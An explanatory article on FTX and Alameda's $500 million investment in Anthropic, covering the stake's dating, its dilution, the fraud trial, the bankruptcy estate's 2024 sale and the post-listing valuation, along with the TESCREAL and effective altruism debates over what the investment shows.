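# FTX and Alameda's stake in Anthropic: the investment, the sale and the dispute over what it shows

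## What FTX bought in Anthropic, and when

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude chatbot. Its largest early investor was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2021 and 2022, companies he controlled paid about $500 million for Anthropic shares, most of a $580 million funding round. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. In 2024, the managers of the bankrupt companies sold the shares for about $1.34 billion.

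People still argue about the investment, mainly because Bankman-Fried was among the best-known donors to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Part of the movement gives priority to risks from advanced AI. Some critics cite the purchase as proof that effective altruist money, or some wider ideology, is behind the AI companies that stress safety. Published accounts disagree about the year of the purchase and the size of the stake, so these facts need to be sorted out before anyone can judge the critics' claim.

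Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI executive, started Anthropic at the beginning of 2021 with his sister Daniela Amodei and five other co-founders. When Anthropic announced the $580 million round in April 2022, it had around 40 staff in one San Francisco office and no public product. It had tried to reverse-engineer the behaviour of small language models, developed methods for making larger ones "helpful and harmless", and produced a dataset that other laboratories could use for the same purpose. It planned to spend the new money on infrastructure for experiments on much larger models.

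Bankman-Fried graduated from MIT in 2014 and, according to The Block, worked for three years as a trader at Jane Street, a quantitative trading firm. In 2017 he founded Alameda Research, a trading firm that made its first profits from differences in cryptocurrency prices between markets. FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money and traded, followed two years later and grew fast. The Information reported that FTX announced $420 million of new funding in October 2021 at a valuation of $25 billion, and that Bankman-Fried was soon asking investors for more at $32 billion.

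Sam Bankman-Fried told the public that he was making money to give it away. Effective altruists call this "earning to give", which means taking a lucrative job and donating the proceeds, on the reasoning that the donations will do more good than working for a charity would. The idea was so central to his public image that prosecutors at his trial worried about its effect on the jury (Schwartz, 2023, *Sam Bankman-Fried prosecutors want to make sure jurors know effective altruism is no defence for fraud*).

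### How the deal came about, and when the money moved

Bankman-Fried gave an interview to *The New York Times* in November 2026, days before Anthropic's planned stock market listing. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, relays the newspaper's account of how the deal began. Bankman-Fried and Dario Amodei moved in the same technology circles and shared a concern about the risks of powerful AI. Mutual acquaintances introduced them shortly after Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Bankman-Fried then invested $500 million in late 2021 for a 13.5 percent stake. The date and the percentage are worth checking against other documents, because the article is unreliable on the later sale. It gives Jane Street's spending as $1.34 billion, which is roughly what the estate received from all the buyers together, when Jane Street's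 purchase in the first batch cost $100 million. The introduction through acquaintances is plausible, but it rests on this one account, given more than five years after the event.

Prosecutors gave a different year. In a letter to Lewis Kaplan, the judge at the fraud trial, they wrote that the defendant had invested approximately $500 million in Anthropic "in 2022", using money whose origin was a central issue at the trial. Anthropic's announcement is dated 29 April 2022, which seems to support the prosecutors.

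The best evidence of what FTX bought and when is an appendix on the last page of Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), which lists the documents that governed the original investment. The bankruptcy estate filed this contract with the court when it sold the first batch of shares. The earliest documents listed are an "M-SAFE" and an agreement to purchase it, both dated 5 October 2021. The parties amended the purchase agreement on 4 March 2022 and again on 27 April 2022, two days before Anthropic announced the funding round.

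A SAFE, short for "simple agreement for future equity", is a common way to invest in a young company. The investor pays now, and the money converts into shares when the company next sells shares at a fixed price. The M-SAFE was presumably a variant of this. If it worked in the usual way, Bankman-Fried's side made its commitment in October 2021 and became a shareholder only in the spring of 2022, with the Series B, Anthropic's second main round of selling shares to outside investors. In that case, the investment could reasonably be dated to either year.

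October 2021 is the better supported date for the cash payment. In February 2024 the estate asked the court for permission to sell the stake, and the crypto news site Unchained, in its report on that motion, wrote that Clifton Bay had paid the $500 million in October 2021. The Block's *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic* gives the same month, but both outlets were covering the same motion and should probably count as one source. Prosecutors mentioned the year only in passing, in a letter about whether the jury should hear what the investment was worth by then.

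The appendix gives the contracts' titles and dates but not their terms. Two amendments within eight weeks could have changed the amount or the payment schedule, in which case some of the money may have moved in 2022. It is safe to say that Alameda's investment arm committed itself in October 2021 and held Series B shares once the round closed. It would be a mistake to describe a 13.5 percent stake "in late 2021", since an ordinary SAFE gives its holder no shares until it converts.

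The $500 million investment in October was larger than the $420 million that FTX announced it had raised that same month.

### The Series B and its investors

Anthropic named six investors in the round. Bankman-Fried, whom it described as the CEO of FTX, led the round. Two of the others were his close colleagues: Caroline Ellison, then co-chief executive of Alameda Research, and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering.

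The remaining three had no such position at his companies, and all had already backed Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a prominent funder of work on AI risk, had led the company's first main round, the $124 million Series A of 2021. The other two had also invested in that round: the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a grant-making foundation that has since renamed itself Polaris Ventures, and Jim McClave, a private investor whom Anthropic's announcement lists without an affiliation. The Anthropic page on the EA Forum, the main online discussion site for effective altruists, also lists Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, among the Series A investors. Neither appears in the Series B announcement.

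Anthropic had raised money from people close to effective altruism some months before Bankman-Fried invested, but his $500 million was about four times the entire Series A.

The announcement is a poor guide to who legally owned the shares, because it names people although the buyer was a company. The seller in the sale contract was Clifton Bay Investments LLC, formerly Alameda Research Ventures LLC, which declared that it owned all right and title to the shares. So the stake belonged to the investment arm of the trading firm, not to the exchange. After FTX collapsed, a user in the EA Forum thread *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic* guessed instead that Bankman-Fried had held the shares personally and mixed his own assets with FTX's. "FTX's stake" is convenient shorthand, and it does little harm because a single bankruptcy case covered all these companies.

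### Shares, price and percentages

Alameda's investment arm held 44,539,240 shares of Series B preferred stock. Preferred shares, the kind companies usually sell to investors, carry special rights and normally convert into common shares when the company lists on an exchange. Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), a Chinese business article whose title means roughly "the most regrettable investment in history", attributes the share count to the bankruptcy court's files. The $500 million purchase works out to about $11.23 a share and 86 percent of the $580 million round.

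The total of 44,539,240 shares comes from a secondary source, but it can be checked against the sale contract. The 24 entries in the contract's list of buyers add up to 29,465,891 shares, all Series B preferred and all sold at $30.0045 each. If the total is right, 15,073,349 shares were left. Huxiu reports that the estate later sold the remainder for $452 million, or about $29.99 a share, which is within two cents of the first price. An error of a million shares in the total would have changed the second price by about two dollars.

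Published accounts differ most on the percentage. Huxiu puts the stake at 13.56 percent, and the 13.5 percent in the *Times* account is evidently the same figure. Reports from early 2024 give 7.84 percent, often rounded to 8. Both figures are correct, but they apply to different dates.

If $500 million bought 13.56 percent of Anthropic, the company was worth about $3.7 billion including the money raised in the round, or about $3.1 billion before it. Anthropic did not publish a valuation. Users in the EA Forum thread found a press report of $4 billion and calculated from it that all the Series B investors together held about 14 percent. At $3.7 billion, their share would be nearly 16 percent. A reporter rounding up would explain the small gap, as would a broader way of counting the shares. On either figure, Anthropic gave up less than a sixth of itself in the round, which rules out the worry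 that gave the thread its title. One commenter observed that it would be very unusual for a company to give up more than half of itself in a single round.

The stake fell to 7.84 percent through dilution. When a company issues new shares to someone else, existing holders keep the same number of shares but own a smaller fraction of the total. Anthropic raised money several more times in 2022 and 2023, and Alameda's investment arm, bankrupt from November 2022, was in no position to buy more. It declared in the March 2024 contract that it had not sold, converted or exchanged any of the shares on offer.

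| | After the Series B | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Series B shares held | 44,539,240 | 44,539,240 |
| Stake in Anthropic | 13.56% | 7.84% |
| Implied total of Anthropic shares | about 328 million | about 568 million |

On these figures, Anthropic added some 240 million shares in under two years, an increase of 73 percent. But Unchained gives the 7.84 percent as a "fully diluted" figure, meaning that the total includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued, such as employees' stock options. Huxiu does not explain the basis of the 13.56 percent. If that earlier figure left out promised shares, the two totals are not quite comparable and the true dilution was somewhat smaller.

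## The fraud trial, the sale of the shares and their value since

Alameda's stake shrank as a percentage but rose in dollar value. When Bankman-Fried went on trial in New York in October 2023, his lawyers wanted the jury to know about the increase. Anthropic was then seeking funding at a valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023), in *Prosecutors don’t want Bankman-Fried’s lawyers mentioning his $500 million investment*, put its valuation that March at $4 billion.

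### The shares in court

In a letter of 8 October, *United States v. Samuel Bankman-Fried* (2023), prosecutors asked Judge Kaplan to exclude evidence of the later value of the Anthropic shares. They alleged that Bankman-Fried had bought the shares with FTX customers' deposits and said they expected to offer evidence of it. Under the precedents they cited, a fraud of this kind is complete once the defendant takes the money, so the later price of whatever he bought with it is no defence. They argued that evidence of the price could only lead jurors to think that customers would get their money back, and Kaplan had already ruled that an intention to repay was immaterial. They added that start-up valuations rest on speculative revenue forecasts, and that FTX's own shares were by then worthless, although investors had valued the company at around $32 billion in 2022.

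The defence replied two days later with an argument about expected value, the sum of a bet's possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Caroline Ellison had just testified that Bankman-Fried was willing to take large risks. According to Blockworks' *SBF defense petitions court to let them bring up Anthropic investment*, she described an analysis that showed a serious financial danger to Alameda, and said he approved $3 billion of venture investments anyway. His lawyers argued that Anthropic's rise was relevant to this testimony because it showed that the investment strategy could work. This argument was cleverer than the one the prosecutors had prepared for, because it concerned his judgement rather than repayment. But one good result is weak evidence that a bet was sensible when he made it, and it doesn't change whose money he used.

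Kaplan sided with the prosecutors. According to the later appeal judgment, FindLaw's *United States of America v. Samuel Bankman-Fried*, he reasoned that the charge was misappropriation and that anything that happened after the moment of misappropriation was irrelevant. The jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts. Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11.02 billion.

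The jury found that Bankman-Fried had defrauded customers, but it did not have to trace the money behind each investment. The appeal judges later listed "investments" in general among the things he spent customers' deposits on. Alameda also had trading income and loans from outside lenders, so the exact sources of the $500 million invested in Anthropic are less certain than the fraud. Still, the prosecutors' account of where the money came from fits the verdict well.

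### The claim that FTX was solvent

Bankman-Fried maintains that FTX always had enough assets to repay everyone. Ayres and Donohue (2024), two law professors who disclosed that they were friends and colleagues of his parents, give the best statement of this view. By their count, prosecutors and their witnesses told the jury 97 times that customers had lost $8 billion. The professors argued that FTX instead had a temporary shortage of cash during a run on the exchange. In September 2023, John Ray, the lawyer who replaced Bankman-Fried as chief executive, reported assets of $6.7 billion and liabilities of $10.6 billion. But Ray counted only the most liquid assets, leaving out 416 venture investments, including Anthropic, and many of the 1,300 less liquid cryptocurrencies that FTX held. The professors calculated that with these assets included and crypto prices recovering, the estate could repay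 all its creditors with interest and have billions left over.

Later events have supported that forecast. In October 2024 the bankruptcy judge approved a plan to repay customers in full, as Bloomberg Law's *FTX Clear to Repay Customers as Firms Seek Slice of $1 Billion* (2024) reported. The distribution scheduled for July 2026 brought the cumulative repayment rate on customers' approved claims to 105 percent.

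On Anthropic, though, Ayres and Donohue's estimate was too high. They used a reported valuation of $18.4 billion and added "roughly $2.5 billion" to the estate. That is 13.56 percent of the valuation, so they seem to have used the original stake without accounting for dilution. The diluted stake of 7.84 percent was worth about $1.4 billion.

Timing is a more serious problem for the argument. In November 2022 the Anthropic stake was probably worth close to the $500 million Alameda had paid for it, since the company was still valued at only $4 billion the following March. That would have covered about 6 percent of an $8 billion shortfall. Bankman-Fried's testimony is also a problem for the argument. He told the jury that he had tweeted "Assets are fine" because he believed Alameda's assets exceeded its liabilities by about $10 billion, and that he deleted the tweet after learning that the margin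 had fallen to a little above zero.

The 105 percent also depends on how the court measured the debts. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) explains that the procedures value customers' crypto in dollars at the prices of 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. Prices were very low then. Customers with coins on the exchange received that day's dollar value plus a little more, and some objected that they had missed the later rise in prices. If FTX had owed them coins instead of dollars, that rise would have increased its debts as well as its assets.

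Bankman-Fried defines solvency as having more assets than liabilities. White, in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal*, calls this Bankman-Fried's own novel definition. That is a little harsh, because lawyers do use a similar balance-sheet test. They also ask whether a company can pay its debts when they fall due, and FTX could not.

The courts did not need to settle any of this. On 12 June 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which reviews cases from New York, unanimously upheld the conviction, sentence and forfeiture. It relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2025 that a person who obtains money by a material lie commits fraud even if he does not intend the victim to end up poorer. Reuters' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* (2026) quotes Judge Barrington Parker, who applied this rule and found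 that FTX customers "were defrauded as soon as Bankman-Fried transferred their money to Alameda". Parker also wrote that whether the investments "appreciated in value is irrelevant as to whether he committed fraud". The judges noted that Bankman-Fried had told the jury he believed Alameda's assets exceeded its debts. Jurors had therefore heard the core of the solvency claim, though not the investments' later prices.

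Bankman-Fried also argued that prosecutors had told jurors the money was gone for good while Kaplan stopped him from showing otherwise. The appeal judges assumed, for the sake of argument, that Kaplan had let the prosecutors go too far, but held that the evidence of guilt was so strong that it made no difference.

In a petition filed on 10 September 2026, Bankman-Fried asks the Supreme Court whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in a fraud case of this type and, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, whether his "crushing fine" is constitutional. The second question concerns the forfeiture, which the Second Circuit treated as a punishment measured by his gains, separate from any repayment to customers. The government's response was due on 16 November, and in late October the docket listed no date for a decision on whether to hear the case.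 White had thought Bankman-Fried's chances were slim even before he filed.

Bankman-Fried had also asked Kaplan for a new trial. In their reply of March 2026, prosecutors dismissed the claim that FTX was solvent as a false narrative, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Bankman-Fried*. Kaplan refused the request in April.

### How the estate sold the shares

The bankruptcy case ran separately from the fraud trial, before Judge John Dorsey in Delaware. In early February 2024 the estate asked him for permission to sell some or all of the Anthropic shares, at different times. Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules* says the estate hoped to choose "optimal" moments after Anthropic's fundraising.

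Some customers objected to the sale, arguing that if Bankman-Fried had bought the shares with stolen deposits, they belonged to the depositors and not to the estate. The two sides compromised before the hearing on 22 February. CryptoPotato reported that the customers accepted the sale on condition that they could claim the proceeds later. A lawyer for FTX told the court that the customers' right to the Anthropic money was no different from their right to any other property of the estate, all of which was going into mixed accounts. Dorsey called the proposed order "appropriate", according to The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*. Who owned the shares mattered much less in practice after the estate later planned to repay all customers in full.

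The estate sold in two batches. In March it agreed to sell 29,465,891 shares, about two-thirds of the holding, to 24 buyers for $884.1 million. More than half went to ATIC Third International Investment, owned by the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, which paid $500 million. Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's former employer, paid $100 million. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* also lists funds managed by Fidelity, at $50 million for 1.5 million shares. At the contract price of $30.0045, those shares would have cost $45 million, the amount EconoTimes later gave for Fidelity. The Block also cited a CNBC report that FTX had ruled out selling to investors from Saudi Arabia.

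The estate sold the remaining 15,073,349 shares to 21 buyers for $452.3 million, under an agreement it filed with the court on 31 May. The largest buyer, the venture capital firm G Squared, paid $135 million. At $30 a share, that would buy 4.5 million shares, or about 30 percent of the batch. BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale* (2024) instead describes the purchase as "about one-third of the 4.5 million shares".

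The two sales brought in $1,336.4 million, about $836 million more than Alameda had paid. This was a modest part of what creditors recovered, and the crypto recovery contributed more to repaying customers. The sale proceeds equalled about an eighth of the $10.6 billion in liabilities that Ray had reported in September 2023. When Dorsey approved the repayment plan, the estate expected to have $14.7 billion to $16.5 billion to distribute, of which the proceeds were 8 or 9 percent.

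### Why Anthropic kept the $500 million

The buyers paid the $1.34 billion to the estate for its shares. Anthropic received none of that money and did not repay any of the original investment.

People sometimes find this odd, because the same estate tried to recover gifts that FTX had made, including $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group. Bankruptcy law treats gifts and purchases differently. When an insolvent company gives money away, its creditors get nothing in exchange, and the law often allows the estate to demand the money back, even from a recipient who did nothing wrong. Anthropic had given Alameda shares in return for its cash, so the creditors already had something of value. If the estate had somehow reversed the purchase in 2024, it would have received $500 million and given up shares that it could sell for $1.34 billion.

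### What the shares would be worth now

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Each old preferred share became 10 common shares, so Alameda's former stake corresponds to 445,392,400 common shares. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, that stake was worth $43.28 billion, the figure in Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026). Adjusted for the conversion, Alameda paid about $1.12 a share and the estate sold at about $3.00.

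An estimate of one buyer's holding supports the ten-for-one conversion. DAMAC, Hussain Sajwani's Dubai property group, paid $50 million for about 1.67 million of the estate's shares, which would convert to 16.7 million common shares. Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic* cites a Forbes estimate that he holds $1.9 billion of Anthropic stock, nearly three-quarters of it from FTX. That puts the FTX portion at about $1.4 billion, or $85 per common share, close to the stock's price of about $88 after it fell 9 percent on its second day. The $3 billion in the headline is Sajwani's own figure, and he has bought more shares since 2024.

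The table applies the first-day close to the main purchases, on the assumption that the buyers kept everything.

| Buyer | Paid in 2024 | Preferred shares | Value at $97.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATIC (Mubadala) | $500 million | 16.7 million | $16.2 billion |
| G Squared | $135 million | 4.5 million | $4.4 billion |
| Jane Street | $100 million | 3.3 million | $3.2 billion |
| DAMAC | $50 million | 1.7 million | $1.6 billion |
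| Fidelity funds | $45 million | 1.5 million | $1.5 billion |
| All buyers | $1,336 million | 44.5 million | $43.3 billion |

Much larger estimates of the stake's value circulate. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) reached its $117.6 billion figure by multiplying 7.84 percent by a hypothetical valuation of $1.5 trillion. Another figure, $75 billion, comes from the same method with a valuation of a little under $1 trillion. The method is wrong because 7.84 percent was the stake in early 2024, and Anthropic has issued a great many shares since then. EconoTimes acknowledged this limitation.

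The top of the price range proposed before the listing, $78 a share, valued the company at roughly $1.4 trillion, which implies about 18 billion common shares. On the same basis, there were about 5.7 billion in January 2024. Alameda's old block would therefore have shrunk to about 2.5 percent of the company. The viral method overstates the block's value about threefold, an error that counting shares avoids.

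*Fortune* mistakenly reported that Jane Street paid the whole $1.34 billion, when it paid $100 million. That mistake probably led to another inflated figure. The headline of Grigera Naón's article put the firm's windfall at $35 billion, which is close to what all 445 million shares would have fetched at $78 each. The body of the article says "over $35 million", presumably a slip for billion.

### The complaint that the estate sold too early

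At the first-day closing price, the estate had missed out on about $41.9 billion by selling. Bankman-Fried criticised the administrators for the sale in his interview with *The New York Times*, and creditors had attacked their asset sales long before. In BeInCrypto's report on the second batch, creditor Sunil Kavuri accused them of selling assets "at a 90% discount" while advisers billed $700 million.

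The critics' best example in 2024 was Solana, a cryptocurrency that FTX held in large amounts. Fortune (2024) reported that the estate had sold tokens at $64 when the market price was about $177. Louis d'Origny, an FTX customer who ran a platform for buying creditors' claims, told the magazine that the estate should have sold them gradually.

The Anthropic sale doesn't fit this pattern. Solana had a public price, so anyone could see the discount, while Anthropic had only reported valuations of $15 billion and $18 billion. The estate's price of $30 a share valued the company at about $17 billion, so the estate got roughly what informed investors then thought the shares were worth. Sajwani's account does suggest some haste, since he says his investment chief rang at 11:30 at night with a couple of hours left to bid. But dozens of buyers, many of them professional investors, took part in the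 two sales, and the second batch sold for almost the same price as the first.

The administrators also had a duty to repay creditors, not to make as much money as possible. According to PYMNTS's *Judge Approves FTX Proposal to Sell Stake in Anthropic*, the estate held $6.4 billion in cash in February 2024. This was well short of the liabilities Ray had reported. If the estate had kept the shares, customers could have lost money from a fall in the price but would have had no clear right to the gains from a rise. In an ordinary bankruptcy, any money left after creditors are repaid with interest goes to the shareholders, and Bankman-Fried was FTX's majority owner.

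The case for keeping the last third of the stake is stronger. The estate's lawyers had told Dorsey early in 2024 that creditors would eventually be repaid in full, and the March sale had since raised $884 million. The 15 million shares that the estate then sold for $452 million would have been worth $14.6 billion at the first-day close, more than all the liabilities in Ray's 2023 report. But the lawyers probably assumed, when they promised full repayment, that the estate would sell the whole stake, and nobody in May 2024 could have known that the price would rise 32-fold. To keep the shares, the administrators would have had to risk money that customers had already waited eighteen months to get back.

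## How critics and defenders read the investment

Creditors care about the price of the shares, but most other people who bring up the stake want to know why a cryptocurrency billionaire was financing an AI company. One answer is that a network of rich people who worry about AI paid for Anthropic. Another is that both the worry and the company came from a family of ideologies with roots in eugenics. Critics often make both arguments at once, though someone could accept the first and reject the second. Anthropic's defenders see a start-up that took money from an investor who liked its mission and who turned out to be a criminal.

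### The money argument

In a 2023 public discussion with the philosopher Émile Torres, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, said that some people left OpenAI and founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was not effective altruist enough (transcript in Truthdig, *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*). She said the new company then got "hundreds of millions of dollars from TESCREAL billionaires", most of it from Bankman-Fried. (TESCREAL is her and Torres's acronym for seven ideologies, including effective altruism.) According to Gebru, effective altruists had persuaded Bankman-Fried to earn to give, and he gave the money to Anthropic because his cause was preventing an AI apocalypse or bringing about an AI utopia.

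The account of Bankman-Fried's recruitment is well supported. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, recounts that William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, met Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate, in 2012 and advised him to earn to give. A decade later MacAskill was advising FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, which committed $14 million to his own Centre for Effective Altruism, $15 million to another organisation he advised, and roughly $7 million to fellowships, prizes and the like.

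However, Gebru's word "gives" blurs the difference between a grant and a purchase. Alameda's purchase was about fourteen times as large as those three commitments combined. A purchase can also serve a cause, but no one can tell from the payment alone whether the buyer was acting as a philanthropist or as an investor.

Gebru takes the money mainly as evidence of who has power over her field. Ten years earlier, she said, people who talked about superintelligence were on the fringe of AI research and she could avoid them. Since then they had come to control so much of the funding that researchers had to accept their ideas or at least deal with them. This claim is more interesting than the usual one that effective altruists secretly run Anthropic, because it requires only that a few donors can change which kinds of AI work get funded, not that anyone gives the company orders.

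The journalist David Z. Morris writes more bluntly that Bankman-Fried "stole a lot of money and handed it over to Anthropic", which Morris calls an "effective altruism-linked AI startup". The theft makes the story worse for Bankman-Fried but adds little to the argument about the effective altruism movement, because where he got the money is a separate question from why he chose to spend it on Anthropic.

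The argument also doesn't depend on Bankman-Fried, because earlier investments and personal ties would suggest a network even if FTX had never bought a share. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says Anthropic took early investment from the AI safety movement's most influential donors, and names Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. Fortune (2025) mentions the FTX stake in an article about Anthropic's hiring of Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei and used to be Dario Amodei's roommate. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation through which Moskovitz gives.

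### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres set out their theory of the ideas behind the money in "The TESCREAL Bundle", an April 2024 paper in the online journal *First Monday*. On a web page of the same name, DAIR, Gebru's research institute, presents the paper as an answer to how artificial general intelligence (AGI) became a dominant goal in AI. AGI has no agreed definition, but it usually means a system that can do almost any intellectual task.

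According to the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system built for specific applications, but nobody can properly test the safety of a system with no defined purpose. Gebru and Torres ask why so many people in AI still treat building such a system as an unquestioned goal. They answer that the values behind that goal come from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics tradition.

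The acronym lists the seven ideologies roughly in the order in which they appeared:

- Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings radically.
- Extropians, the first organised transhumanists, believed in limitless growth of intelligence and lifespan.
- Singularitarians expect AI to improve itself until it far surpasses people.
- Cosmists want to spread through the universe and re-engineer it.
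- Rationalists train themselves to reason better, and many of them have concluded that AI matters most.
- Effective altruists, as Torres sees them, apply the rationalists' approach to morality.
- Longtermists hold that the far future should weigh very heavily in what people do now.

The link to eugenics runs through transhumanism. Julian Huxley, who named transhumanism in a 1957 essay, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, describes two waves of eugenics. Early eugenicists tried to change the population over generations by controlling who had children. From the 1990s, according to the paper, a second wave of eugenicists hoped to use genetic engineering and other technology to "improve" people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven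 ideologies share this ancestry, many of the same members, a belief in a coming utopia or apocalypse, and discriminatory attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ.

At the Truthdig event, Torres explained how longtermists get from ethics to AI. By one estimate, 10^58 people could live in the accessible universe, most of them digital. About 1.3 billion people live in poverty today. If the aim is to help as many people as possible, future people take priority, because lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^40 would be worth 10^18 lives in expectation, over a hundred million times the present population. Someone who accepted this calculation would have a reason to put a fortune into AI instead of malaria nets.

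The paper discusses Anthropic only briefly. According to Globaia's retelling, *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, the paper states that former OpenAI vice-presidents founded Anthropic and raised $704 million within a year, mostly from people aligned with the bundle, including Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried's FTX, which put in $500 million. The $704 million combines the Series A and Series B, and FTX contributed 71 percent of it.

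The paper treats the stake as one entry in a longer funding history. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to an institute that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. Thiel, Elon Musk and Tallinn were early backers of DeepMind. Musk, Thiel and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015, and Open Philanthropy later added $30 million. Gebru described this history to the Truthdig audience as a cycle in which the same circle of people panics about who will control AGI and founds another company to save humanity. The other funding fits that description even without FTX's investment.

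The theory does offer an explanation for why a man who feared powerful AI would pay to have more of it built. Gebru and Torres call utopia and apocalypse "two sides of the same coin". People who believe that AGI will either save everyone or kill everyone conclude that the right people should build it first, and investing in Anthropic would be consistent with that belief. According to Jaiswal, the paper adds that talk of safety lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity's future while they make unsafe products and gather power.

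But the explanation fits almost anything. Gebru counts the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development as part of the same cycle, because Musk signed it and then announced his own AI company. If both funding AI and calling for a pause confirm the theory, an investment in Anthropic is weak evidence for it.

Some retellings also go further than Gebru and Torres's paper, which set out to explain the race to build AGI. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI, cites them for the claim that the intellectual roots of the AI safety movement lie in second-wave eugenics. This shifts the accusation from the people building AGI to the people worried about what they build. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under "xAI", Musk's company, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI.

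### The dispute over the acronym

The main objection to the term TESCREAL is that it lumps together people who disagree. Ozy Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, in the magazine *Asterisk*, compares Yudkowsky with the investor Marc Andreessen, both of whom Gebru and Torres include under the term. Yudkowsky thinks AI will probably wipe out humanity and wants research stopped indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks it will be the most beneficial invention in history and that anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths.

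Brennan concedes that the concept is useful up to a point. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech, and an outsider to Silicon Valley might notice that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both expect AI to transform the world and intelligence to spread across the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres takes the shared premises of a conversation to be the beliefs of everyone in it. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, and they generally don't rely on tiny probabilities multiplied by 10^58 future people. Those who worry about AI mostly think that it is coming soon and could well go badly, which would be reason enough to act even if only the present generation counted.

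Others have made similar objections with more sympathy for the critics. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how people talk about AGI, warns that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) distinguishes the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it. On this view, the ideas critics call TESCREAL belong to one conception, and people can reject it while still wanting AI to be safe.

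Gebru and Torres answer that they invented the acronym because the same people kept turning up in every movement it names. Their standard example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, helped to found longtermism and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres told the Truthdig audience that AI optimists and doomers imagine the same future and differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone. Gebru and Torres also state in their paper that not everyone who wants to build AGI subscribes to these worldviews.

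This works well for Bostrom and less well for an ordinary donor. Shared offices and conferences are good evidence of a social network, but they don't show that each member holds all seven sets of beliefs. Gebru conceded at the event that rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which make up the last four letters, do not have to involve transhumanism, though she thought a habit of maximising some quantity ran through all seven. The concession matters because the link to eugenics runs through transhumanism, and Bankman-Fried's known connection was to effective altruism. To link his investment to eugenics, a critic would need evidence about his own beliefs.

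### The defence

Defenders point out that start-up founders normally talk to many rich people and take money from those who like the project, and nobody assumes that the company has adopted an investor's philosophy. They add that Bankman-Fried looked respectable at the time and that the professional investors who backed FTX did not uncover the fraud either. Brennan, defending the effective altruism movement, adds that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud and that any large enough social movement will contain some people who do evil things.

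This is a good answer to anyone who blames Anthropic for the fraud, but a weaker one to Gebru, who is asking why Bankman-Fried wanted to invest. By his own account, he and Dario Amodei shared a concern about the risks of powerful AI, and an investor who "liked the mission" for that reason fits the money argument exactly. The two sides agree about more than they admit, but they disagree over whether his reasons for investing tell us anything about Anthropic.

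Tallinn, who led the Series A, has complicated the defence a little. He had the impression that the founders did not want venture capitalists' pursuit of profit to play a big part in their early strategy. He was talking about the first round and pointed out that Bankman-Fried invested later. Still, if he is right, Anthropic, unlike most start-ups, began by choosing investors partly for their outlook.

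### What the Amodeis say about effective altruism

Anthropic's leaders have mostly distanced themselves from effective altruism. In a 2025 magazine interview, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said she was "not the expert on effective altruism", did not identify with the terminology and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, told the same magazine that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

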